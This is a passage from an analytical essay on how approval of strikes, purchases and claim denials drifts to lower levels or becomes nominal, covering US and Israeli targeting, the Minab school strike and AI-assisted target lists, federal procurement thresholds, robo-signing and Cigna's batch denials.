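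Bryant's third objection is that the Times offered no evidence for its implication that civilian deaths had risen because commanders moved approval downward. He is largely right, since an account of a terrible strike approved by a sergeant doesn't show that a general would have refused it. Bryant cites the military's own study as evidence to the contrary.

### Did delegation kill more civilians?

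The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered that study in December 2017, after press reports about rising casualties. Researchers at the National Defense University finished it in April 2018, and the Pentagon released a censored version the following February. The study covers US air and artillery strikes in the Middle East and Africa from 2015 to 2017, and draws on the military's confirmed casualty figures and interviews with personnel. It found "temporary increases" in the number of civilians killed and wounded, according to The Cipher Brief, a national security publication. Bryant quotes its conclusion that delegating target engagement authority "did not directly cause any increase in civilian casualties".

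That conclusion is hard to interpret because, according to the study's first footnote, the report "does not attempt to explain causality" for the observed rise in casualties. Two analysts who had advised the study group pointed this out in Just Security. A study that doesn't explain the rise can still rule out one cause, for instance by examining each fatal strike and finding that the approver's rank made no difference, but the public version doesn't show that anybody did this. That version is about two dozen pages long, and the Pentagon blacked out the whole section on cities.

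Two members of the study group dissented from a related finding, that the procedures for identifying targets had not added to civilian casualties. They doubted what interviews could reveal, arguing that military personnel are generally unaware of a misidentification when it happens, according to the Nuhanovic Foundation's *Pentagon; Review of Civilian Casualties resulting from United States operations*. The same problem affects the finding on delegation, because a colonel who approved a strike on a family he mistook for fighters would tell an interviewer that his approvals had gone well.

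Misidentification also gives a reason to think the study may have been right, at least about the non-combatant value. If everyone believes that the people in a house are fighters, the casualty estimate is zero, and the strike stays at the lowest approval level whether the limit is zero or 10. Raising the limit would therefore have had little effect on this kind of error. Reclassification could have had a larger effect, because it skips the review that might have corrected the identification.

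The casualty figures were incomplete too. Airwars, a monitoring group in London, collects local reports of civilian deaths, and its totals were always far higher than the military's.

| Date | Civilian casualties the military acknowledged | Airwars estimate of deaths | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2017 | 220 | 2,700 | 12 |
| Mid-2017 | About 600 | Up to 5,000 | 8 |
| January 2019 | 1,190 | At least 7,200 | 6 |

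The first row comes from the Los Angeles Times, the second from a 2017 interview in The Cipher Brief, and the third from a later analysis in the same publication. Bryant objects that outside groups rely on unvetted reports, some of which Islamic State invented. That may explain part of the gap, but the military also relied on outside reports. *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures* (McNerney, Tarini and colleagues, 2022), an assessment that Congress required, found that such reports accounted for 58 percent of the civilian casualties the military identified from 2015 to 2017. It also found that the military demanded more proof than its stated standard required before accepting a report.

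The falling ratio makes it hard to infer a trend in deaths from the official figures. The military acknowledged a growing share of the deaths that Airwars counted, so a rise in the official total could reflect more deaths or more thorough counting.

The military probably didn't miss the same share of deaths at each approval level, so undercounting would distort a comparison between levels. A senior official told Military Times that it was hard to know whether civilians had been trapped in buildings hit by dynamic strikes, the strikes for which faster approval mattered most. Two of the New York Times's sources said that Talon Anvil turned drone cameras away at key moments. Suppose that strikes approved by generals kill 10 civilians and an equal number of strikes approved lower down kill 20. If the military detects half of the deaths in the first group and a quarter in the second, it will record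 five deaths for each, and delegation will seem harmless.

Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser who helped write the 2018 study, told the Times that the casualty rate in Syria rose every year Talon Anvil operated, reaching about 10 times the rate in similar operations in Afghanistan. A rate accounts for the growing number of strikes, so it is better evidence than a raw total, but this comparison is between two different wars. Lewis is also one of McNerney's co-authors, so the study, the later assessment and the Times's figure are less independent than they look.

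Even a perfect count would leave the problem of separating delegation from everything else that changed. The number of civilian deaths is

deaths = number of strikes × average deaths per strike

Suppose there are 500 strikes a month and every 100 strikes kill two civilians on average, for a total of 10 deaths a month. If faster approval allows 1,000 strikes a month, deaths double to 20, even though no single strike has become riskier. An investigator reviewing the files would find nothing wrong with any approval and could truthfully write that delegation hadn't "directly" caused the increase.

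Now suppose the fighting moves into a city, where deaths rise to six per 100 strikes. The 500 strikes under the old approval system would kill 30 people, and the 1,000 under the new one would kill 60, which is 50 more than the 10 killed before either change. Delegation alone would have added 10 deaths, and the move into the city alone would have added 20. The other 20 result from the two changes together, so they can't be assigned to either one.

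Approval authority moved down as the coalition prepared larger offensives. MacFarland got his wider authority a few months before the Iraqi attack on Ramadi. Townsend's delegation to colonels and the December directive came as the coalition turned to Mosul, a far larger city. In January and February 2017, coalition aircraft released more than 7,000 weapons, the most in any two months of the war until then. The retired general Jack Keane told The Cipher Brief that by the battle for Raqqa that summer, commanders no longer had to check with higher authorities before attacking. The planned offensives were a reason to delegate, and they would also have raised casualties. Approval levels would therefore have fallen as casualties rose even if delegation had done no harm.

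Civilian deaths in Raqqa also had explanations unrelated to the approver's rank. According to CBS News, a study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, found that encircling the city pushed the militants further into it and prevented the creation of safe routes out. The coalition deployed few ground troops of its own, so the people directing strikes had less reliable information about who was a civilian. Its Syrian partners had little training in avoiding civilian harm.

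A better test would compare strikes just below a commander's non-combatant limit with strikes just above it, in the same city and month. These strikes should be similar except for who approved them. Researchers would need each strike's approval level, casualty estimate and actual harm, but self-defence strikes often had no formal estimate. McNerney and colleagues recommended a better system for storing such data. In May 2026, the DoW Inspector General (2026), who audits the renamed Department of War, reported that the department's components had stopped funding their civilian-harm data platform and had lost or reassigned many of the staff who worked on civilian harm.

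## What changes when machines help produce the targets?

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. A Patriot's software classifies the objects its radar detects and recommends which to shoot. The crew can order each launch or let the battery fire automatically unless they stop it. On March 23, one battery's software classified a British Tornado returning to base as an enemy missile. The aircraft did not answer the battery's identification signal, and the crew had about a minute to decide. They fired in self-defence, killing both men aboard. Ten days later, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

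In a 2005 review, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot crews ran their batteries largely automatically and had been trained to trust the software. That would have suited a heavy missile attack, in which a hesitant crew could die. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriots engaged only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, so nearly everything on the radar was friendly. The board pointed out that some sixty batteries had millions of chances to misread a friendly aircraft. With two million chances, an error rate of one in a million would still produce about two mistakes. The board recommended giving operators more control.

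The crews had formal authority over each launch, but much of the real authority lay with the software. A Patriot reacts only to objects that fly near it, so the number of decisions its crew faces depends on how many aircraft and missiles other people send into the area. When software also proposes whom to attack, an army can increase that number itself.

### The order of October 7

Immediately after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, the Israeli military gave mid-ranking officers the authority to approve strikes that risked killing up to 20 civilians each. Earlier limits had allowed officers to risk five civilians and, on rare occasions, ten, according to The Jerusalem Post. The New York Times revealed the order in December 2024, after interviewing more than 100 soldiers and officials. The order also let officers attack rank-and-file militants at home among relatives and neighbours, instead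 of waiting until the militants were alone outside, according to *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war*, a Reuters summary of the investigation published by ThePrint.

This was a formal delegation that also raised the limit, as if the imaginary manufacturer had let department heads sign for four times as much and buy more kinds of things. The military also removed a second limit, on the total number of civilians its strikes could put at risk each day.

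A daily limit restricts the total number of civilians that officers may put at risk in a day, which a limit per strike can't do. Suppose officers may risk 20 civilians per strike and 200 per day. Once they have approved ten strikes at the maximum, the next one has to wait until tomorrow or go to someone more senior. Without the daily limit, the hundredth strike needs no more approval than the first, and nobody has to decide whether the total is acceptable.

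The most dangerous strikes still went to the high command, which on a few occasions approved attacks that it knew would put as many as 100 civilians at risk. Keeping a decision with senior people doesn't guarantee caution, because they may want the strike even more than their subordinates do.

Airwars, the monitoring group whose casualty counts exceeded the US military's in Iraq and Syria, recorded 136 strikes in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people. Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* quotes the Times's finding that this was almost five times as many as the group had recorded in any comparable period anywhere. The order can't explain the whole difference, because Gaza is very crowded and the bombing was unusually heavy, but the figure fits a rule that allowed 20 deaths where officers had once needed permission for six.

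In its reply to the Times, the military acknowledged that its rules had changed after October 7 but said its methods had consistently followed the law. It called the conflict "unprecedented and hardly comparable" to others. A senior officer, speaking anonymously, said the leadership had believed Israel faced an existential threat. In November 2023 the military halved the number of civilians that officers could risk in attacks on low-level targets, though the rules stayed far looser than before the war.

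### Lavender and the 20 seconds

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine on software called Lavender. Six intelligence officers who had served in the war told him that Lavender rated how likely Gaza's residents were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and that at its peak it marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants.

According to these officers, staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand about two weeks into the war and found that about 90 percent were correct. The military then allowed officers to use the lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, reviewed dozens a day, and was little more than a "stamp of approval". The main check was whether the person was a man, since the armed groups have no women in their ranks.

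One person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, but would need 18,500 hours, or more than nine years of full-time work, at half an hour each. Ten reviewers could finish the quick version in three days and the slower one in most of a year. An army that wanted to use the whole list within weeks had to find hundreds of qualified reviewers, review very quickly, or leave most of the names alone.

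A quick check can be useful if it looks for the most common error, but this one mostly didn't. If one name in ten was wrong, a list of 37,000 contained about 3,700 people who weren't militants. The officers said the errors included men who shared a militant's name or had ended up with a militant's old phone, and listening for a male voice would not catch any of those.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts who is a terrorist. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to independently examine whether each target met the legal definition and the military's own rules.

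The two accounts conflict on what Lavender is, but not necessarily on how people reviewed its output. A rule can require an independent examination while the person responsible spends 20 seconds on it, which would be nominal approval. Testimony from six anonymous officers can't establish how common this was, and some units may have been much more careful. Records of how long analysts had each file open could settle the question, but the military hasn't published any.

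### Separating the order from the software

The order came within hours of the attack, but the officers said Lavender's lists weren't widely used until about two weeks later. So a large number of machine-made targets can't have caused the order. Military leaders wanted to hit more targets at greater risk to civilians, and they could have done so from a list compiled by hand.

| What changed | Where the change came from |
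|---|---|
| Which officers could approve a strike | The order |
| How many civilians a strike could put at risk | The order |
| Whether officers could attack militants at home | The order |
| The limit on the daily total | A separate decision by commanders |
| How many people were on the target list, and who | The software, and the people who chose its settings |
| How long an officer spent on each name | Local practice and pressure of time |

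The software and the order also made each other more dangerous. Under the old limits, a long list of junior militants would have been less useful, because most of them lived with their families and officers would have needed special permission to attack them at home. The order would have led to fewer strikes if analysts still had to find every militant themselves. If the software increases the number of candidates tenfold and the order quadruples the number of civilians allowed per strike, the total number of civilians that officers may put at risk rises fortyfold.

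Software also helped to estimate how many civilians were in a building, which affected whether a strike fell within the limit. The Times reported that the military often relied on a "crude statistical model" based mainly on mobile phone use, instead of watching the building closely. Suppose 80 people normally live in a building and the model estimates from phone traffic that three quarters of the neighbourhood has fled. The estimate is then 20, and a mid-ranking officer can approve the strike. If half the residents stayed, 40 people are at risk, and the decision should have gone to someone more senior. The error has lowered the level of approval without anyone breaking a rule or reclassifying anything.

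The Jerusalem Post's summary of the investigation also says that Israel struck so quickly that it was hard to confirm targets, and that it often failed to review civilian harm afterwards. Without those reviews, the military was unlikely to discover how often its estimates were wrong.

### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. Within 24 hours they had hit more than 1,000 targets with help from the Maven Smart System, according to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Maven, a platform run by the software company Palantir, combines satellite images, drone video and intelligence reports and helps identify possible targets. O'Connor puts the total after a month at 13,000. The White House counted more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

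Such a system was originally needed because people couldn't look at everything the military collected. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports the satellite company Maxar's estimate that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images. Maven does a first pass and flags objects of interest for analysts. By the time of the Iran war, Maven also contained Anthropic's model Claude and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

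Early in the campaign against Islamic State, each deliberate target took weeks of work, which limited how many could reach an approver. Software that cuts this work to minutes removes that limit without giving the approver more time. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the time operators have to review target files is "exceedingly small" and that mistakes will follow.

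A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but that rate doesn't measure review time, because the military had chosen many of the targets before the war. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* describes a target list that the US had built over decades, with scrutiny from military lawyers. Human reviewers would normally have rechecked the targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If 50 reviewers had each worked 12 hours, they would have had 36 minutes for each of 1,000 targets, and ten reviewers would have had about seven. The number of reviewers isn't public, so the speed of the bombing alone doesn't prove that the approvals were nominal.

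### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026) identified by name at least 157 people who died, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. Staff had started sending the children home after learning that the war had begun, but many parents hadn't arrived yet.

The school building was less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been inside its perimeter. Satellite images show that a wall separating them appeared between 2013 and 2016 (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*). A preliminary military inquiry concluded that the United States was responsible for the strike. People briefed on the inquiry told The New York Times (2026) that officers at Central Command had produced the strike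 coordinates using outdated information from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

The Decoder, citing a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that a US intelligence analyst flagged the change in 2019. The analyst did so in a digital tool that wasn't connected to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating the database, which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its replacement is years behind schedule.

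There may also have been warnings closer to the strike. CNN reported in July that senior commanders had bypassed database warnings that intelligence on targets in Iran was out of date, according to Press TV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026). Press TV is Iranian state media and has a motive to present the report in the worst light, but O'Connor also writes that US officials have blamed ignored warnings, old intelligence and over-reliance on AI.

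Accounts differ on the AI's role. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reported in September that a Pentagon investigation had found that AI-assisted targeting was a contributing factor. Palantir said there was no evidence that its software was at fault, and Semafor's sources blamed people. The Arms Control Association says the school was on an AI-generated target list but calls AI's role in the strike unclear. These accounts could overlap. If Maven drew on the old database, the site could have been on both a human-made list and a machine-generated one.

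Pentagon officials stress that commanders, not Maven, decide what to strike. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, likewise said in June that a human makes the final decision, but that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played at Minab. These statements probably describe the procedure accurately, but they don't show how much the human knew when deciding. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion article in Foreign Policy In Focus, argues that a person who sees only a final recommendation and has seconds to respond isn't exercising independent judgement. No public evidence shows that the approver at Minab was in that position.

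### An unfinished inquiry and a smaller staff

An official told the Associated Press that the US military had evidence almost immediately that a missile had hit the school site (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The formal inquiry has taken far longer. Lawmakers say the general in charge submitted a first version of the report in April and Central Command then held on to it (CNN, carried by KEYT). In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026).

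In July, lawmakers demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). Three days later, CNN reported that military leaders had not yet ordered a standard review of the underlying intelligence (republished by Egypt Independent as *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, 2026). The Pentagon still hadn't released its findings by late November.

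Many of the staff who might have pressed for answers had already left. The Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year, and officials told The Intercept (2026) that the remaining staff may not investigate major incidents such as Minab. Central Command's civilian-harm team fell from ten people to one, according to Politico figures cited in torre.news' *Pentagon gutted civilian watchdogs before Iran school strike*.

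The people who left included Wes Bryant, the former strike controller who had defended the military's approval system against the reporting on Talon Anvil. According to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026), he had become a senior adviser at the centre. The programme he worked on called for mapping civilians' locations before an attack. Current and former officials told Allam that it would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the previous year. They may be right, but some of them had worked on the programme, and nobody has shown that it would have caught the error at Minab.

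Allam's sources, more than a dozen current and former national security personnel, also said the administration had lowered the level of authorisation needed for lethal force and broadened the categories of people it could target. That would be downward drift by formal delegation, and it is consistent with a February 2025 directive that loosened approval for strikes outside conventional war zones. But the sources were describing the administration's use of force in general.

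### Would a more senior approver have caught it?

The drift of approval authority to lower ranks is the weakest explanation for Minab. Nobody has publicly identified the officer who approved the strike, and senior commanders reportedly decided to bypass the warnings. A higher-ranking approver working from the same file wouldn't have helped much, because a wrong label makes a strike look routine at every rank, as with the misidentified houses in the war against Islamic State.

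Bad data was clearly part of the cause, but it is not a complete explanation, because several reasonable checks could have exposed it. The school had a public website with photographs of its pupils, and anyone could see the building in satellite images. The analyst's note from 2019 was stored in another system. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that even an automated comparison with Google Maps might have flagged the site for a person to examine.

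US doctrine also has an optional step for finding such mistakes, called target vetting, in which staff check the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable to skip it on the first day of a new campaign, but it remains unclear whether anyone did it for the school. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also described targeting as a neglected career and said that as early as 2017 he could barely find people for it. If he is right, the military was using software to produce more targets while it was short of people who could check them.

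The reported warnings make it more plausible that approval was nominal, but a warning about old data may be less informative than it sounds. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 first-day targets in Iran carried such a warning, and an analyst needed two hours to update the data for each one. That would be 600 hours of work, or three ten-hour days for a team of 20. Commanders could have postponed the attack, dropped the 300 targets, or gone ahead. Someone who sees the same warning on every third file will also find it easy to dismiss.

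A commander who understood the warning and accepted the risk made a real decision, even if it was a terrible one, but a commander who dismissed 300 warnings together to keep to the schedule gave each target only nominal approval. The available reports don't show which happened. In either case, the school was a fixed building and didn't require the immediate decision that a mortar crew firing on American troops would. Leaving it off the first day's list until somebody had looked at a recent image would have had very little downside.

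I think the evidence points to bad data as the main cause, inadequate checking as the second, and the approver's rank as a distant third. Software may have made the checking worse by allowing so many strikes at once, or by making old information look current, which invites automation bias. But the software's role is still largely inference because the inquiry has not been released.

Central Command's response is consistent with this diagnosis. Bloomberg reported in September, as summarised in The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*, that since the strike the command has tightened its procedures for reviewing and refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises an attack. It also worked with Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office to make dozens of changes to the Maven software, which can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies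 and help analysts judge whether a building is in civilian use. Analysts also have more public information to draw on.

Palantir has since made civilian protection part of its sales pitch, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026). Larry Lewis, the former Pentagon adviser who helped write the 2018 casualty study, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features, so they don't get them. He thinks it's more important that somebody checks the results of strikes afterwards, because otherwise a military can't tell whether its tools are making things better or worse.

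The new version of Maven still can't correct the official database, so a person has to act on whatever it flags. A better detector will also produce more flags, and each one takes time to resolve. Commanders reportedly bypassed warnings before Minab, and they could bypass the new ones too unless a strike must wait until someone resolves them.

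## Does the same thing happen in companies and public offices?

Senior staff's attention is scarce in offices that buy supplies or process paperwork, as it is among strike commanders, but these offices leave better records. The US government publishes the spending limits below which its purchases get less scrutiny, so anyone can check how far those limits have moved.

### Raising the limit

Two limits matter most. Below the micro-purchase threshold, a government employee can usually buy something without collecting competing quotes. Below the simplified acquisition threshold, a contracting officer (an official with the power to sign contracts) can choose a supplier based on informal quotes. *Rules Versus Discretion in Public Procurement* (Carril, 2019) describes the usual procedure above the second limit. The officer writes a formal evaluation plan, a team scores the proposals, and the best-rated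 firms go through another round of negotiation. Firms that object can file a formal protest.

A higher limit is downward drift only if purchases of the same inflation-adjusted value now get less scrutiny. Something that cost $2,500 in 1994 costs about $5,400 today, so a limit that rose by that much would only have kept up with inflation. The limits below come from the government's *Table of effective dates for MPT and SAT*, and the 2025 equivalents use the consumer price index.

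| In force from | Micro-purchase limit | In 2025 dollars | Simplified limit | In 2025 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994–95 | $2,500 | $5,400 | $100,000 | $210,000 |
| September 2006 | $3,000 | $4,700 | $100,000 | $158,000 |
| October 2010 | $3,000 | $4,400 | $150,000 | $220,000 |
| October 2015 | $3,500 | $4,700 | $150,000 | $202,000 |
| August 2020 | $10,000 | $12,300 | $250,000 | $309,000 |
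| October 2025 | $15,000 | $15,000 | $350,000 | $350,000 |

For 25 years the micro-purchase limit lagged behind prices. By July 2020 it was worth about a fifth less than in 1994, so scrutiny had slightly increased in real terms. Regulators then implemented an increase that Congress had approved in 2017, which nearly tripled the limit at once. Most of the loosening in real terms came from that one public decision rather than from gradual drift.

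The October 2025 increase is harder to classify. In the Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2025), the agencies responsible wrote that they intended to "maintain the status quo" by adjusting for inflation, as a law requires every five years. Yet they raised the micro-purchase limit by 50 percent, when prices had risen only 23 percent since August 2020. The gap exists partly because the law counts inflation from late 2017, when Congress approved the old limit. Adjusting for inflation since then gives about $13,000, which the law rounds to the nearest $5,000, making the new limit $15,000.

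Rounding mattered even more for the simplified limit. The formula gives about $325,300, which rounds up to $350,000 because limits of that size are rounded to the nearest $50,000. The agencies had always used the March price index but switched to April's, which they said reflected inflation more accurately. With the March index, the formula gives about $324,300, which rounds down to $300,000. Prices rose 0.3 percent between the two months, so the switch raised the limit by $50,000.

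The agencies estimated that the new micro-purchase limit would cover about 49,000 more awards a year, a 9 percent increase, and that the new simplified limit would cover about 5,000 more, a 2 percent increase. Many commenters on the rule wanted limits of $25,000 and $500,000, as a bill in Congress proposed. The agencies replied that this was outside the scope of an inflation adjustment.

The same rule also lowered the rank needed to approve some contracts awarded without full competition. At most civilian agencies, an $18 million contract of this kind used to need approval from the head of the buying organisation. The organisation's competition advocate, a less senior official, can now approve it because the threshold rose from $15 million to $20 million.

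### Staying just under the limit

The government has separate, higher limits for emergencies, and over the years it has widened what counts as one. In 1995 the higher simplified limit covered only contracts performed abroad in support of military and similar operations. After the September 2001 attacks, regulators added defence against terrorism and against biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological attack. In 2019 they added cyberattacks, foreign disaster relief, and declared emergencies and disasters at home. If the head of an agency determines that a purchase qualifies, the simplified limit is now $1 million at home and $2 million abroad. Each addition gives officials another way to justify using the higher limit for a purchase that could have waited.

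Even without an emergency, a buyer can avoid review by changing the size of the purchase. Suppose a department head at the imaginary manufacturer can approve up to $50,000 and needs a $60,000 repair. She can split it into two $30,000 bills or trim the work until it costs $49,900. Ivars and Olave Cruz (2025), in *Contract Shifting vs. Contract Splitting in Public Procurement*, found officials in Colombia doing both. Splitting avoids the review without changing what the company spends, whereas trimming also changes what the company buys and may save money.

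Researchers detect this behaviour by counting purchases on either side of a limit. Suppose that, without a limit, the manufacturer would make 100 purchases just below $50,000 and 100 just above it. If the ledger instead shows 150 below and 40 above, the manufacturer trimmed about 50 purchases to fit under the limit and never made another 10. Economists call the pile-up below the limit bunching. They can use it to estimate how many purchases moved, but an investigator has to open the files to find out which ones.

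Palguta and Pertold (2017), in *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, studied a Czech reform that let public bodies choose which firms to invite when a purchase fell below certain new limits. Before the reform, officials had no reason to aim just below those limits. Afterward, purchases bunched there in construction and services and, to a lesser degree, in goods. Among the manipulated contracts, the chance that the winner was a firm with anonymous owners tripled. An official who only wanted to save time would have no obvious reason to prefer such firms, though this doesn't prove corruption in any particular case.

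The American evidence looks more innocent. Carril examined federal contracts from 2006 to 2016 and found a spike just below $100,000, the limit for simplified purchasing at the time. In 2011, when the limit rose to $150,000, there were spikes at both amounts. After that the spike moved to the new limit, which suggests that it didn't just reflect a preference for round numbers.

Carril found little sign of splitting, which federal rules forbid, even though it would be the obvious explanation for the spike. The spike looked the same among offices that had bought from a given firm only once that year, and so could not have split a purchase into two contracts with that firm. It also looked the same among offices that had bought a given type of product only once. The number of contracts rose when the limit was raised. If officers had been splitting purchases, it should have fallen, because fewer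 purchases would have needed splitting.

Carril measured the increase by estimating how many contracts of each size there would have been if the limit had stayed at $100,000. The estimate starts from the pattern before 2011 and adjusts it using the change in contracts far from either limit, which the new rule shouldn't have affected. The higher limit added about 4,100 contracts a year, worth more than $500 million. Officers had evidently been giving up some purchases altogether to avoid the paperwork, which was a loss only if those purchases were worthwhile.

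### Signing without reading

Nominal approval on a large scale came to light in American foreclosure cases in 2010. In many states, a bank that wants to repossess a home must give the court a sworn statement about the debt, signed by an employee who has checked the records. As foreclosures multiplied after the housing crash, employees signed these statements in bulk without checking them, a practice known as robo-signing.

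Xee Moua, a loan documentation officer at Wells Fargo, testified that she signed as many as 500 foreclosure papers a day. HousingWire reported that she checked only whether her own name and title were correct. At that rate, she had about 58 seconds for each paper if she did nothing else for eight hours.

The US housing department's inspector general investigated the five largest servicers of government-insured mortgages (HUD OIG, 2012). Mortgage News Daily's *OIG Audit* reports that one Bank of America manager had signed 67,908 documents in about two years, based on a shipping log. Another manager at the bank spent two or three minutes on each document, but used the time to read the first paragraph and find where to sign.

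Managers set how fast workers had to process documents. American Banker's *Government Reports Detail Pressure on Foreclosure Workers* reports that Bank of America expected some workers to process up to 50 documents an hour and rated them partly on volume. Wells Fargo cut the time allowed for returning documents from 5–7 days to 24–48 hours, according to National Mortgage News' *HUD Audits Detail 'Robo' Behavior on FHA Loans*. Bank of America replied that the findings concerned old practices it had since addressed.

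Wells Fargo also gave untrained employees titles such as "vice president of loan documentation", according to The Real Deal's *Large mortgage servicers’ managers were complicit in improper foreclosure practices* (2012). One of them had previously worked at a pizza restaurant. An auditor who measured drift by the signer's rank would have seen vice presidents signing the papers and concluded that nothing was wrong.

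The Federal Reserve described a "pattern of misconduct and negligence" in testimony to the House Financial Services Committee in July 2011. But regulators found few foreclosures that should not have gone ahead, according to the GAO, Congress's audit agency. Most of the borrowers were probably behind on their payments, so a careful signer would have found little to correct on most days. That helps explain how the shortcut lasted, even though the court was relying on the signer to catch the exceptions.

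In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on how doctors at the health insurer Cigna signed off on denying claims. Software called PXDX compared a patient's diagnosis with the tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for it, and claims that didn't match went to a company doctor for denial. Former Cigna doctors said they signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files, and one said it took 10 seconds to do 50 at a time.

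Internal records showed more than 300,000 denials in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. One doctor was responsible for 121,000 of them, which is about 40 hours of work at that speed. Spending five minutes on each claim would have taken five years of full-time work.

Insurance rules in many states require a doctor to review a claim before the insurer denies it on medical grounds, so Cigna's doctors kept formal authority over these denials even though the software effectively decided them. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, told ProPublica that reviewing each denial by hand would be an "administrative hassle" and would mean hiring many more doctors.

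Before PXDX, though, Cigna paid many of these small claims without reviewing them, because a review cost more than the bill. In 2014, for example, it was paying every claim for a certain nerve test. Staff estimated that adding the test to the PXDX list would produce more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. Former executives said an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so on those figures, denying the claims would save money only if nobody read the files.

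Cigna also had little chance of learning about its mistakes, because it expected only 5 percent of patients to appeal. It refused to cover a $350 vitamin D test for Nick van Terheyden, a physician, and another of its doctors rejected his first appeal. Seven months after the test, an independent doctor read his medical record and overturned the denial. If 30,000 of the 300,000 denials had been wrong and those patients had appealed at the expected rate, Cigna would have heard from 1,500 of them.

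Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system existed to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that doctors rejected claims without examining them. It added that the reviews happen after treatment, so they don't deny anyone care. It didn't answer detailed questions about the numbers. When two customers later sued in California, Cigna called the lawsuit "highly questionable", according to The Hospitalist.

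### When the reviewer was the problem

The strongest evidence for approval at lower levels comes from an experiment in Punjab, Pakistan, described in *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (Bandiera, Best and colleagues, 2020). The researchers worked with the provincial government and a sample of 600 procurement officers in 26 districts. These officers bought everyday supplies for public offices, and government monitors had to approve the paperwork. The researchers shifted authority from the monitors to some of the officers and offered some a bonus for good performance. Comparing the groups separated the effect of authority from that of the bonus.

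Officers with more authority, but no bonus, paid 9 percent less for goods of the same quality. The effect was larger where the monitor tended to delay approvals until the end of the fiscal year, probably because suppliers charge more when they expect to wait months for their money. Bonuses worked only where the monitor didn't cause delays. An officer with an incentive to buy cheaply can't do much if somebody else controls when the supplier gets paid.

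The monitors were supposed to stop officers from wasting money, yet prices fell when the monitors had less power. They may still have prevented some waste, but less than their delays cost. VoxDev's *Autonomy*, a summary of the experiment, concludes that checks before purchase are probably doing more harm than good in many places, and recommends rigorous audits afterwards. It also warns that greater autonomy could attract dishonest people to the job, which the experiment couldn't measure because its officers were already in their posts.

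Carril's American study reached a similar conclusion with a different method. When the limit for simplified procedures rose in 2011, contracts between $100,000 and $150,000 no longer needed the full procedure. Compared with contracts whose rules hadn't changed, their cost overruns fell by an average of $2,800, or 32 percent of the usual overrun. Delays fell by about six days, or 7 percent, and contract modifications fell by a similar proportion. The combined improvement was small, about 0.03 standard deviations, but it followed a reduction in scrutiny, which is supposed to make results worse.

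Carril's preferred explanation is that rules stop officers from using their judgement. An officer who knows that a firm did good work last year can easily rehire it under the simplified procedure, whereas the full procedure favours firms that write good proposals. The study measures how smoothly a contract ran, which is only a rough guide to whether the government got something useful, although the two were correlated in a sample of technology projects. The higher limit also changed which purchases took place, so some of the improvement could come from a different mix of contracts, but Carril argues that this is unlikely to explain most of it.

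Carril used these results to build a model in which some officers serve their agency and others serve themselves. Carril estimated that the first kind handle about 82 percent of transactions and that complying with the full rules costs an average of $12,800 per contract. The model implies that the best simplified limit would be $345,000. The limit adopted in 2025 is almost the same, but the estimate is based on contracts signed before 2011, when a dollar was worth more. The model also counts a purchase as valuable if the agency values it, whether or not the public would.

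Studies of different countries could disagree because the share of self-serving officials varies. Carril cites research in which discretion improved results in Italy and worsened them in Hungary. A reviewer mainly slows officials down if most of them want a good deal for the public, but could be well worth the delay if many are steering contracts to their friends, as the Czech results might suggest.

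### Approving changes to software

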